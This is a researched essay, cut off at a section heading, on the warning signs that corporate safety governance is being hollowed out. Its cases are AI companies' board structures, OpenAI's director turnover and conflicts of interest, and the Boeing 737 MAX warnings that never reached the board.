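# Signs that a company's safety governance is being hollowed out, and which of them outsiders can see

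## What safety governance is and what it means for it to be hollowed out

Safety governance is the people, bodies and rules inside a company that can find out about the dangers of its products and stop or change what management does. An aircraft manufacturer, a drug maker or an AI developer may have a board committee for safety, a team that tests products before release, a written policy on which test results must delay a launch, and a channel for staff to raise concerns. The law requires some of these, and companies set up others by choice.

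Such bodies can lose their power without disappearing. Enron, Theranos and Boeing all had distinguished board members while their problems were building. Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in 2001. Theranos, a blood-testing company, closed in 2018 after reporters exposed its faulty tests. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019. AI companies now raise the same worry. Several have built unusual structures to restrain themselves, and they describe the stakes in strong terms. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the AI developer's share prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

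### How a company is controlled

Shareholders own a company, but a board of directors is in charge of its affairs under the *General Corporation Law* of Delaware, the US state whose law governs Anthropic and OpenAI. Shareholders elect the directors and, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, must also consent to some major transactions. The board is responsible for almost everything else. It leaves daily business to a chief executive and other officers, whom it can usually appoint and dismiss.

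A company's charter and bylaws set the rules for how it is governed. The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is on file with the state and sets out the company's purpose, its classes of shares and their votes. The bylaws cover meetings, votes, committees and the removal of directors, and private companies seldom publish them. The charter overrides the bylaws where they conflict, and it can give some of the board's powers to someone else.

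Some less familiar provisions of the Delaware statute matter for safety. A board may set up a committee of one or more directors and give it most of the board's powers. The board's resolution or the bylaws set the committee's authority, so a board that created a safety committee can generally narrow that authority later. Directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers are fully protected by law in that reliance, so a director who believed a reassuring report has a strong defence if it proves wrong. Whoever holds a majority of the votes can generally remove any director without giving a reason.

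Control therefore tends to follow the votes. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital investors in a typical startup buy preferred shares and take seats on the board, through which they influence budgets, strategy and the choice of senior managers. Some AI companies have tried to limit the influence of profit by becoming public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. That purpose still depends on someone with votes caring about it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company thought this corporate form insufficient because it permits directors to weigh the public's interest but does not make them answerable to the public.

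### How the AI companies are built

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since a restructuring in October 2025, that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which runs the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's equity after the restructuring, but it appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety in both organisations and can halt a model's release. Most Foundation directors also sit on the Group's board.

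Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation controlled partly by a trust and partly by its co-founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity, elects four of the seven directors. The co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing that November. The directors elected by the trust are a majority only when all four of their seats are filled. In early October 2026 one of the four was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, with the chief executive able to break a tie. Vacancies are ordinary, and the trust has the power to fill this one.

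Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group are units of listed companies, Alphabet and Meta Platforms. Investors cannot buy shares in either unit, and the parent's management and board make the final decisions, even if the unit has its own safety committees. The founders of both parents hold supervoting shares, which give them a larger share of the votes than of the equity.

xAI, the developer of Grok, became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. In SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the company told investors that Musk would control the election of directors through shares with ten votes each, and that it would use the exemptions that the Nasdaq exchange grants to a "controlled company". An analysis of the prospectus, Huxiu's *SpaceX招股书详解* (2026), put Musk's share of the votes after the listing at about 82% and noted that the exemptions free SpaceX from having to seat a majority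 of independent directors. Anthropic also counts as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, so the label by itself does not separate the two.

### What a working structure needs

A safety structure needs members who are free to disagree, information about dangers, staff and money, the power to stop a decision, rules that management cannot rewrite alone, and a way for employees to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which set the conditions for the company's restructuring, is a good example because it includes clauses for five of these six requirements.

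Someone must be able to say no to the chief executive without losing their position. On a board, this is the role of independent directors, members with no job, large financial interest or close tie that would give them a reason to please management. OpenAI agreed that independent directors would form a majority of the Group's board, although the board itself decides who qualifies. It also agreed that the chair of the safety committee would not sit on that board. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) argues that safety staff below board level also need protection from removal. Caputo's model is the US Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed only for cause.

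Even directors who are free to disagree cannot object to a danger they don't know about. Under the memorandum, the committee's chair may attend every meeting of the Group's board and receives the same safety information as the board, but the clause does not entitle the chair to anything that management keeps from the board. Caputo described how such a gap could arise at OpenAI as it stood in 2024. A team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to an internal advisory group, which decided whether to pass a case on to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the advisory group, so a board that wanted to check on the chief executive depended on people the chief executive had chosen.

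Reading test reports, repeating tests and questioning engineers take staff and money. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the people, research access and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Caputo would go further and give safety teams dedicated funding that does not depend on the company's growth, so that nobody's livelihood suffers when a finding delays a product.

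The memorandum gives the safety committee the power to halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, but the committee has to choose to step in. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The position is less clear at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that sends such decisions to the board.

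A board's legal power can also fail when the board uses it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board exercised its right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fan and Nguyen recount that nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and that within a week Altman was back and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns, so the episode is weak evidence of how a safety veto would fare. But it shows how much a board depends on the staff and investors it may have to overrule.

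A safety body's powers last only if management cannot change the rules when they become inconvenient. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to alter its mission or its governance guidelines, and the Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of mission or of control. The safety committee's authority is less protected. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing it, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent.

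The memorandum has no clause on objections from employees. OpenAI may well have a channel for them in its own policies or under state law, so the omission is only weak evidence that it lacks one. The requirement matters because staff usually see safeguards deteriorate before directors do. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for the chemical industry from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, recommends drawing on employees because they know at first hand how systems deteriorate. An engineer who sees a colleague skip a test on a manager's orders needs to be able to report it to someone other than that manager without losing their job.

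### Hollowing out, and what can be mistaken for it

A safety body is hollowed out when it loses power, information, independence or resources but keeps its name and formal existence. For example, a committee still meets, but management now picks its members, or a testing team keeps its title but loses half its people. A whole governance structure is hollowed out when it keeps its form but loses one or more of the six requirements. These include protected rules, which hold the bodies' powers in place, and a channel for employees, which carries much of the information.

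Safety governance can be hollowed out without anyone intending it. HSE observes that most systems and procedures deteriorate over time, and that the failures discovered after a major accident often surprise senior managers who sincerely believed the controls worked. Audits can also miss the deterioration, because some check only that the right systems are in place, not whether they deliver safety. Outsiders make the same mistake when they judge a company's safety governance by counting its committees and policies.

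Hollowing out differs from open abolition. A company that announces the end of its safety committee may be doing more damage than one that lets the committee wither, but investors, regulators and staff know about the change and can respond. When the committee is hollowed out, they are left relying on one that exists only in name.

Hollowing out is also a change, so it presupposes an earlier state that was better. Some structures were weak from the start. The chief executive's hold on OpenAI's advisory group in 2024, as Caputo described it, was part of the published design. SpaceX disclosed Musk's control before it sold any shares to the public. A structure that was always weak may restrain management less than one that has weakened partway, and it would be odd to rate it more highly because it declined less. xAI is a harder case than SpaceX, its parent, because Fan and Nguyen, writing before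 the merger, counted it among the startups whose structures grew out of concern about AI safety.

Companies also reorganise for good reasons, such as when they grow, merge, or find two committees doing the same work. To tell a legitimate reorganisation from decay, one can check who now meets each of the six requirements. If a dissolved team's staff, budget and right to object have all moved to another body with equal access to the board, the company has lost little of its safety governance.

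OpenAI's restructuring shows why the answer may take time. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final terms protected the nonprofit better than earlier proposals had, but she doubted that directors who serve on both boards could ignore the prospect of profit. OpenAI argues that shared directors avoid "fragmented governance". It has kept the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the Group's board, and in September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on similar terms. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that had followed the restructuring closely, wrote in its *November update* that OpenAI's use of the new structure might matter more than its legal terms, and named five signs to watch over the following year.

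### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers have long worked with signs of this sort. Suppose a chemical plant has a rule to inspect its relief valves every six months. These valves let gas escape before a vessel bursts. Five inspections are overdue in January, forty in June, and more than a hundred in December. The growing backlog is a leading indicator. Nothing has leaked, but the plant has less and less reason to believe the valves will open. If a valve sticks and the vessel explodes, the explosion is a lagging indicator.

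HSE defines a leading indicator as a routine check that key activities happen as intended, and a lagging indicator as evidence that a desired safety outcome has failed. On that definition, a small leak that hurts nobody counts as a lagging indicator, because a control has failed. For a company's governance, it is more useful to call an indicator leading if it appears before the harm and lagging if it appears with the harm or after it.

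The backlog might have an innocent explanation. Perhaps the plant doubled the number of inspections it requires, or put them off until a planned shutdown. HSE advises companies to set a tolerance for each indicator and to investigate when the figure passes it. How much a backlog should change an observer's opinion depends on how often well-run plants have one too.

After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers, an independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker examined the company's refineries. The panel concluded that reliance on lagging indicators had "impaired BP's ability to measure, monitor and detect" deterioration (quoted in Hopkins 2009, *Thinking about process safety*). Another main finding was that companies should not treat figures on personal safety, such as injuries from falls, as a measure of the risk of fires and explosions.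 AI companies could make a similar mistake, for instance by treating the number of safety papers they publish as evidence that their safety team can delay a launch.

Outsiders need leading indicators because they have to act before an accident or collapse for their actions to protect anyone. A regulator can order an inspection, an investor can sell, and an engineer can turn down a job offer. The absence of accidents is weak evidence of safety because, as HSE points out, chance often decides whether a failure ends in a minor incident or a catastrophe. Major accidents tend to need gaps in several layers of defence at once, so a company whose governance has decayed may go for years without a major accident.

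Outsiders can't look up the maintenance backlog the way a plant manager can. Companies have to publish little about how they govern themselves, as Aprill told Stokel-Walker, and the amount varies among AI companies. Anthropic and SpaceX now file reports as listed companies. OpenAI had filed only confidential paperwork for a possible listing by June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), though it has agreed to publish an annual report on its mission. Alphabet and Meta report on their whole business, of which the AI unit is one part. These differences can mislead, because a company that publishes a lot gives its critics more to find and may look worse than one that publishes almost nothing.

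## Independent directors who leave, are replaced or have conflicts

### How a board loses its independence

A board can lose the members who restrain management while every rule about the board stays the same. Imagine an AI company whose seven directors are the chief executive, two investors and four independents. One independent, the only one who has worked on AI safety, keeps asking why engineers cut a test short. She loses several votes and resigns, citing other commitments. That leaves three independents and three other directors, so the independents can no longer win a vote on their own. The chief executive suggests candidates for the empty seat, and six months later it goes to the head of a firm that sells software to the company. The contract is small enough for the board to count the new director as independent, so the board officially has four independents again.

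The three remaining independent directors have lost the colleague who knew which test to ask about, and they depend on management for most of what they hear. They have also seen what happened when a director kept asking questions. Even if everyone acts in good faith, some may assume that someone has dealt with the matter, and others may decide that it isn't worth another fight.

Director turnover is not bad in itself, since directors who stay for decades can grow too close to management to question it. A vacancy, such as Anthropic's in October 2026, shifts the balance of votes while it lasts.

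Replacing a director may also cost the board expertise, even if the number of independent members stays the same. The board can end up like that of Theranos, which had former statesmen and generals but few people who understood blood tests. Outside financial interests can compromise directors who stay. A director who owns shares in one of the company's suppliers has a reason to want the company to keep spending, and one who takes consulting fees from the company, as a director of Enron did, has a reason to keep management happy.

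### Whether departures predict trouble

Most of the statistical evidence comes from ordinary listed companies, where economists can measure financial harm but not safety. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, followed 16,497 independent directors at 2,282 companies between 1999 and 2010. They counted 7,154 departures by comparing the directors listed in each company's consecutive annual statements to shareholders. In an average year, 7.5% of independent directors left, and more than a third of companies lost at least one. At that rate, a board with ten independent directors would lose at least one in slightly over half of years.

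Because most of these exits were routine, the economists built a statistical model of who leaves. Reaching 70 more than tripled a director's chance of leaving in a given year, and poor attendance more than doubled it. A recent appointment to another company's board raised it by about a fifth, and a recent change of chief executive raised it by about a quarter. The economists called a departure a surprise if the model had given the director a better than 75% chance of staying another year. About 30% of departures met that test.

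Expected departures did not predict trouble. Surprise departures did, over the following twelve months:

| Event | Average frequency per year | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Correction of past accounts because of irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 percentage points |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 percentage points |
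| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors received badly | 18.8% | 3.1 percentage points |

The shares of companies with a surprise departure also returned 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a month less than those of companies that had lost no independent director. Corrected accounts were a quarter more common after a surprise departure, but they are rare to begin with. Nearly four in five companies with a surprise departure had none of the events in the table during the next year, so such a departure justifies little more than a closer look at the company.

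These figures could mean that losing a good director weakens the board and so causes trouble, or that directors leave when they see trouble coming. To test this, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at 124 cases in which a director had died. Directors who die haven't left to escape a scandal, so if losing a director caused the trouble, it should also follow deaths. They found no such effect on profits or on the combined measure of bad events. They concluded that directors mostly leave because they expect trouble and want to protect their reputations or avoid the extra work of a crisis.

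The test covered so few deaths that it could miss a moderate effect, and the economists could not rule out that departures caused the extreme falls in share price. Even so, the result changes what outsiders can infer when a director flees. The departure is a useful warning, because insiders know things that outsiders don't, but it doesn't show that the board has become weaker. The result also suggests that the independent directors with the most reputation to lose have a reason to leave just when the company most needs someone to object.

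Directors who leave seldom explain why. In a smaller sample of 361 announcements, only two of the surprise departures came with a stated disagreement with management. Most directors gave no reason or a personal one, such as too many commitments. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also cite work by Bar-Hava and others, who found that directors generally do not give their true reasons. Investors seem to recognize only part of what a surprise departure signals, since share prices fell by roughly half a percent around these departures and then lagged for a year.

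These results may not apply to AI companies. None of the outcomes was an unsafe product, and all of the companies were listed. Since 2004, listed companies in the US have had to announce a director's departure within four business days, but private companies such as OpenAI have no such duty. The economists also excluded a company's data for any year in which more than five directors left, because the departures probably resulted from a fight over control. OpenAI's 2023 crisis involved fewer departures, but it was more like such a fight than like the quiet exits in the study.

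### The OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman

Four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. They were the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. In a statement that appears in TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, the board said Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, held the other two seats, and Brockman quit the same day.

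One of the directors' concerns became public later. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the board had known little about his personal investments. Without a list of the startups he owned, the directors could not work out how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. If the report is right, the board lacked the information it needed to use its power to police conflicts of interest.

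Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned after four days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024.

At first, the new board had nobody with a background in AI risk comparable to that of Toner, an AI policy researcher. Paul Nakasone, the former head of US Cyber Command, joined in June 2024, according to Inside Philanthropy, and brought expertise in security. The new board's first AI safety specialist, Carnegie Mellon University computer scientist Zico Kolter, joined that August, after about nine months without one.

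Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, gave the critics' reading that the directors most concerned with safety had lost their positions while Altman had kept his. Salib, a law professor, accepted that the dispute might at first have looked like ordinary corporate politics, with a board resenting a powerful founder. He changed his mind when several safety researchers resigned over the following months, reasoning that people who believed in the danger would hardly give up such influential jobs without a serious reason. This is an inference about motives, and it relies more on the later resignations than on the events of November.

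A more favourable account starts from the independent review's finding that safety was not the reason for the dismissal. A company also has good grounds to look for new directors when its board removes a popular chief executive without preparing staff or investors and then struggles to explain why. Kolter's arrival, though late, restored some of the lost expertise.

Neither account fits the pattern of directors who leave before bad news comes out. Toner and McCauley used a board's strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, and left after the attempt failed, while Sam Altman stayed. Whether or not the dismissal was wise, every later OpenAI director knows the outcome.

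### OpenAI's two boards in 2026

In June 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's board had eight members, and all but Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Three more people joined the Foundation's board by September, and two of them also joined the Group's board. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now serve on both.

The two directors who joined both boards in July are bankers. David Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a digital bank in Latin America, and Robin Vince is chief executive of BNY, a large US financial services company. The OpenAI Foundation said it chose them for their experience leading global institutions through technological change and for their philanthropic work. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, called the appointments the clearest sign yet in OpenAI's governance that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Quartz (2026)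 reported that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were leading the preparations. Vince had spent 26 years at Goldman, and Vélez had worked at both banks.

Past jobs like these are only weak ties. A company about to go public needs directors who can read its accounts, and Vince was once Goldman's chief risk officer, a job that involves telling profitable departments to stop. A more reasonable worry is that each director chosen for financial expertise takes a seat that someone with other knowledge might have filled, and that a board that spends its meetings on going public has less time for test results.

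Paul Christiano's appointment in September was a contrary sign. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, until 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a senior adviser at the US government body that tests advanced models. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and may attend the company's board meetings but not vote. In its announcement, the Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He kept his government post but agreed to stay out of that body's work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations.

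In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it rose to the occasion. He said that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

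That request is a good guide to how much outsiders can infer from his appointment. Someone willing to publish such views before joining the board is more likely than most to object once on it. But one appointment is evidence about the appointee and what OpenAI was willing to accept at the time, not about whether the other directors will listen.

Critics also doubt the motive for appointing Christiano. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company's conduct in the year after its restructuring, calls the overlap between the boards a structural conflict of interest. OpenAI had agreed with the attorneys general to have a second director who served only the Foundation, and the site notes that Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over safety incidents. It calls the appointment the bare minimum and suspects it was a public relations move. The timing fits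 that suspicion, but it also fits a search for a rare kind of candidate who had to resolve conflicts with a government job.

In its earlier description of the plan, OpenAI wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation, which suggested that someone would give up a seat on the company's board. Instead, OpenAI met the requirement when the Foundation recruited a new director, Christiano, and the existing shared directors stayed on both boards. With the two bankers, the number of shared directors rose from seven to nine, although the overlap fell slightly as a share of the Foundation's board, from 88% to 82%. The choice to recruit is defensible, because Christiano added expertise that moving an existing director would not have.

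The arrangement also limits the directors it is meant to keep independent. Kolter and Christiano, the Foundation board's two specialists in AI safety, are its only members without a vote on the company's board, where they can only listen and argue. If the company's directors disagree with them, the two have to act through the Foundation. Its safety committee can halt a release, but company directors hold nine of the eleven seats on the Foundation's board.

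### Stakes in OpenAI's business partners

Conflicts of interest at OpenAI became easier to see in the spring of 2026, when *Musk v. Altman* came to trial. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI who now runs a competitor, had sued over its shift towards profit and wanted the court to remove its chief, Sam Altman. On 12 May, Musk's lawyer displayed a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) reports that the largest were $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in the drug developer Retro Biosciences.

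Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, but he confirmed in testimony that he has an indirect interest through the startup investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. This makes his outside holdings more important, because when OpenAI signs a contract with Helion, he may gain more from Helion's side of the deal than from OpenAI's.

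OpenAI's defence relies on recusal, which means keeping a person with a conflict out of the decision. Altman testified that he was recused "on both sides" when OpenAI agreed in 2024 to buy future energy from Helion. He also told the court that the board had to approve the final terms of a deal with Reddit, in which he then held shares, and that others were in the room when he negotiated. He left Helion's board in March 2026, as the two companies explored a larger deal. He has rejected Musk's claims of wrongdoing.

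Recusal keeps a person with a conflict out of the final vote, but it doesn't stop them from influencing the decision in other ways. Altman told the court that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it. The House Oversight Committee cited a later press report that he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of $35 billion, compared with its private valuation of $5.4 billion. If his $1.7 billion stake reflects the lower figure, the deal would have raised it to about $11 billion on paper. According to the same report, some employees stayed out of an online discussion of the investment because they feared their words would end up in court, and the board can't get an honest opinion from staff who avoid the subject.

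The committee's letter opened an inquiry and made no findings. According to the letter, the board that took over after Altman's return had reportedly set up an audit committee to review such conflicts, and OpenAI had not disclosed the details. An audit committee is the right remedy if its members have no stake in the deals, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

Altman may not be the only one with a conflict of interest. *OpenAI Report Card* lists Altman, D'Angelo and Brockman as owners of shares in Cerebras, a chip maker with a large contract to supply OpenAI with computing power. It adds that Sierra, an AI company led by Taylor, is an OpenAI partner. D'Angelo sits on both of OpenAI's boards, and Taylor chairs both. A director who owns part of a supplier has to step aside when the board considers that supplier, which leaves fewer directors to judge the chief executive's conflict.

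The size of a holding matters a good deal. Reuters puts Altman's Cerebras stake at $3.2 million and the contract at $10 billion, while the critics' site puts the contract at $20 billion. The stake is trivial for someone whose fortune Forbes estimates at $4 billion, and it would be odd to treat it like the holding in Helion. The site gives no amount for D'Angelo's shares. People who understand AI well enough to oversee it have often invested in it, so a rule against all such holdings would exclude many of the best-informed candidates.

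These stakes also threaten safety less directly than they threaten OpenAI's finances. They could affect safety because suppliers of chips and power earn more when OpenAI grows quickly, so a director who owns part of a supplier has a personal reason to dislike a long pause. Nobody has shown that one of these stakes affected a decision about a dangerous model.

### When a departure is a warning

Who left is usually the most informative detail. Outsiders learn almost nothing when a 72-year-old steps down after a decade. They learn much more when a mid-career director who recently opposed management leaves after two years, or when several directors who had voted the same way leave. In the study of listed companies, share prices reacted worse when the departing director had sat on the governance committee.

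Directors rarely explain why they leave, so a missing explanation is weaker evidence than it may seem, and a stated disagreement is especially valuable. A director who names a dispute in public has given something up to do so, and outsiders should take the claim seriously while remembering that it comes from one side.

When an independent director is replaced, outsiders can check the successor most easily, because even private companies often announce appointments. They can compare the old and new directors' expertise, employers and financial holdings. They can also check how long a seat stays empty. A two-month vacancy may reflect a careful search, but after a year the company's leaders are probably willing to leave the seat empty.

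OpenAI in 2023 meets most of these conditions. The directors who left had just opposed the chief executive, the outline of the dispute was public, and for nine months nobody on the board had a background in AI safety. The 2026 appointments differ because the eight earlier directors kept their seats when the new ones joined. Critics can fairly object to the overlap and the business ties, but those reflect how the board is structured and are not signs that a dissenter was pushed out.

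A departure by Kolter or Christiano would be more revealing. If Christiano went back to research and another safety specialist took his place within a few months, the board would be about as independent as before. If he resigned after his colleagues overruled him on a release, and the chief executive of a large customer took his seat, outsiders would have good reason to think the safety committee had lost its independence, even though every seat was filled.

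## Safety information that does not reach the board

Boeing's directors met regularly and had five standing committees while the company developed the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Shareholders later alleged that nobody on the board was assigned to oversee the aircraft's safety.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, and in some conditions they tipped the nose up. Boeing's engineers added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push it back down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened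 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, and another 157 people died.

### Where the warnings stopped

A safety concern at Boeing would normally go from an engineer or test pilot to the managers of the aircraft programme, then to the division's executives, and then to the chief executive and the board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes several warnings that stopped early on that path. The staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records and holding two dozen official interviews.

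In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of Boeing's authorized representatives, who are Boeing employees allowed to check designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew about the test. House investigators found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA, though Boeing had no legal duty to share the result.

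In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Another concern, in 2016, was that the software might activate repeatedly. Boeing's engineers did not resolve either problem before the aircraft entered service, and both contributed to the crashes.

Some engineers also wanted the MAX to have synthetic airspeed, a system that estimates an aircraft's speed from other data and can help to reveal a faulty angle sensor. Boeing's 787 already had it. In 2013 a technical pilot objected that it would probably jeopardise one of the programme's main goals, letting pilots move from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training. A 2014 internal document recommended the system anyway, as one of eight changes to prevent accidents in which pilots lose control. According to an engineer's complaint reported by the *Seattle Times*, staff raised the idea three times,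 and the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, turned it down because of cost and training. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the House investigators that he first heard of it from the press.

The warnings of Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, got a little further. In June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, about exhausted workers and pressure to keep up production. More than three dozen unfinished aircraft stood outside the factory waiting for parts, so workers had to do jobs out of their usual order. "All my internal warning bells are going off," Pierson wrote. Campbell met him five weeks later. By Pierson's account, he told Campbell that the military would halt production in such conditions, and Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson took early retirement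 that summer. After the Lion Air crash he wrote to the chief executive and then, in February 2019, to the board, about three weeks before the second crash.

Hindsight makes these warnings look clearer than they were at the time, and even a diligent board could not have judged every sensor on the aircraft. Engineers propose many changes to a new aircraft, and managers have to reject some. Leverkuhn said that Boeing had a detailed process for such proposals and turned some down because of schedule, cost or a lack of need. Pierson's concerns were about the factory, but the sensor that failed on the Lion Air flight was a refurbished part that a mechanic had fitted the day before.

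A board can look for patterns. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives, and 39% of those who replied said they had perceived "undue pressure", while 29% feared consequences if they reported such pressure. Even a director without an engineering degree could see that these answers cast doubt on the approvals the representatives were signing. The House investigators learned of the survey from a whistleblower.

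### Pressure over cost and schedule

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed much of this on pressure to hold down costs and deliver on time. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to an aircraft's electronics have broken something that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of support for flight tests and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. Managers put a countdown clock in the room where they reviewed the programme, and Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the first flight. At its peak the Renton factory built 52 aircraft a month. Using estimates from the credit-rating agency Moody's, the committee calculated that this output would have earned Boeing $624 million to $780 million.

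The clock is weak evidence because most companies set deadlines and reward managers who meet them. Leverkuhn called the clock an "excitement generator" that also reminded staff of the schedule. The cut in testing is more worrying, although nobody has shown that the lost hours would have exposed the fault in MCAS.

The goal of avoiding simulator training affected safety more directly, because it gave managers a reason to reject equipment that might have helped pilots. It also gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a warning that calling MCAS a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In 2016 Boeing got the FAA's permission to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual, hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that made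 the software more powerful. The FAA officials who gave permission did not know about the redesign, and the House investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

How far up the company responsibility went is still disputed. The House report blamed the technical pilots' campaign against simulator training on an implied message from management. The Justice Department settled a criminal fraud charge with Boeing in January 2021 on the basis that two technical pilots had misled the FAA and that senior management had not facilitated the deception. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022. The directors look bad on either account. If senior executives knew of the problems, they apparently didn't tell the board, and if they didn't know, the board was relying on badly informed people.

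### What the law expects of directors

Delaware's duty of oversight is known as the Caremark doctrine, after a 1996 case about a health care company. Directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them about the company's central risks, or if they knowingly ignore a serious warning it produces. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor judgement or ordinary carelessness, so these claims usually fail.

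Courts have become more receptive to claims against directors when the danger concerns a company's main product. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a claim proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. *Boeing*, by Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), places the Boeing decision in this recent line of cases.

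Morgan Zurn, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, issued that decision on 7 September 2021. Pension funds for public employees in New York and for firefighters and police officers in Colorado led the lawsuit. They sued on Boeing's behalf because the crashes had cost the company billions of dollars. A company's board normally decides whether the company should sue, so the funds had to show that most of the directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability and could not decide fairly. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, called this "extremely difficult to do" but ruled that the funds had done it. They had adequately alleged both kinds of failure: the lack of a reporting system for airplane safety and the neglect of a serious warning.

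### What the shareholders alleged about the board

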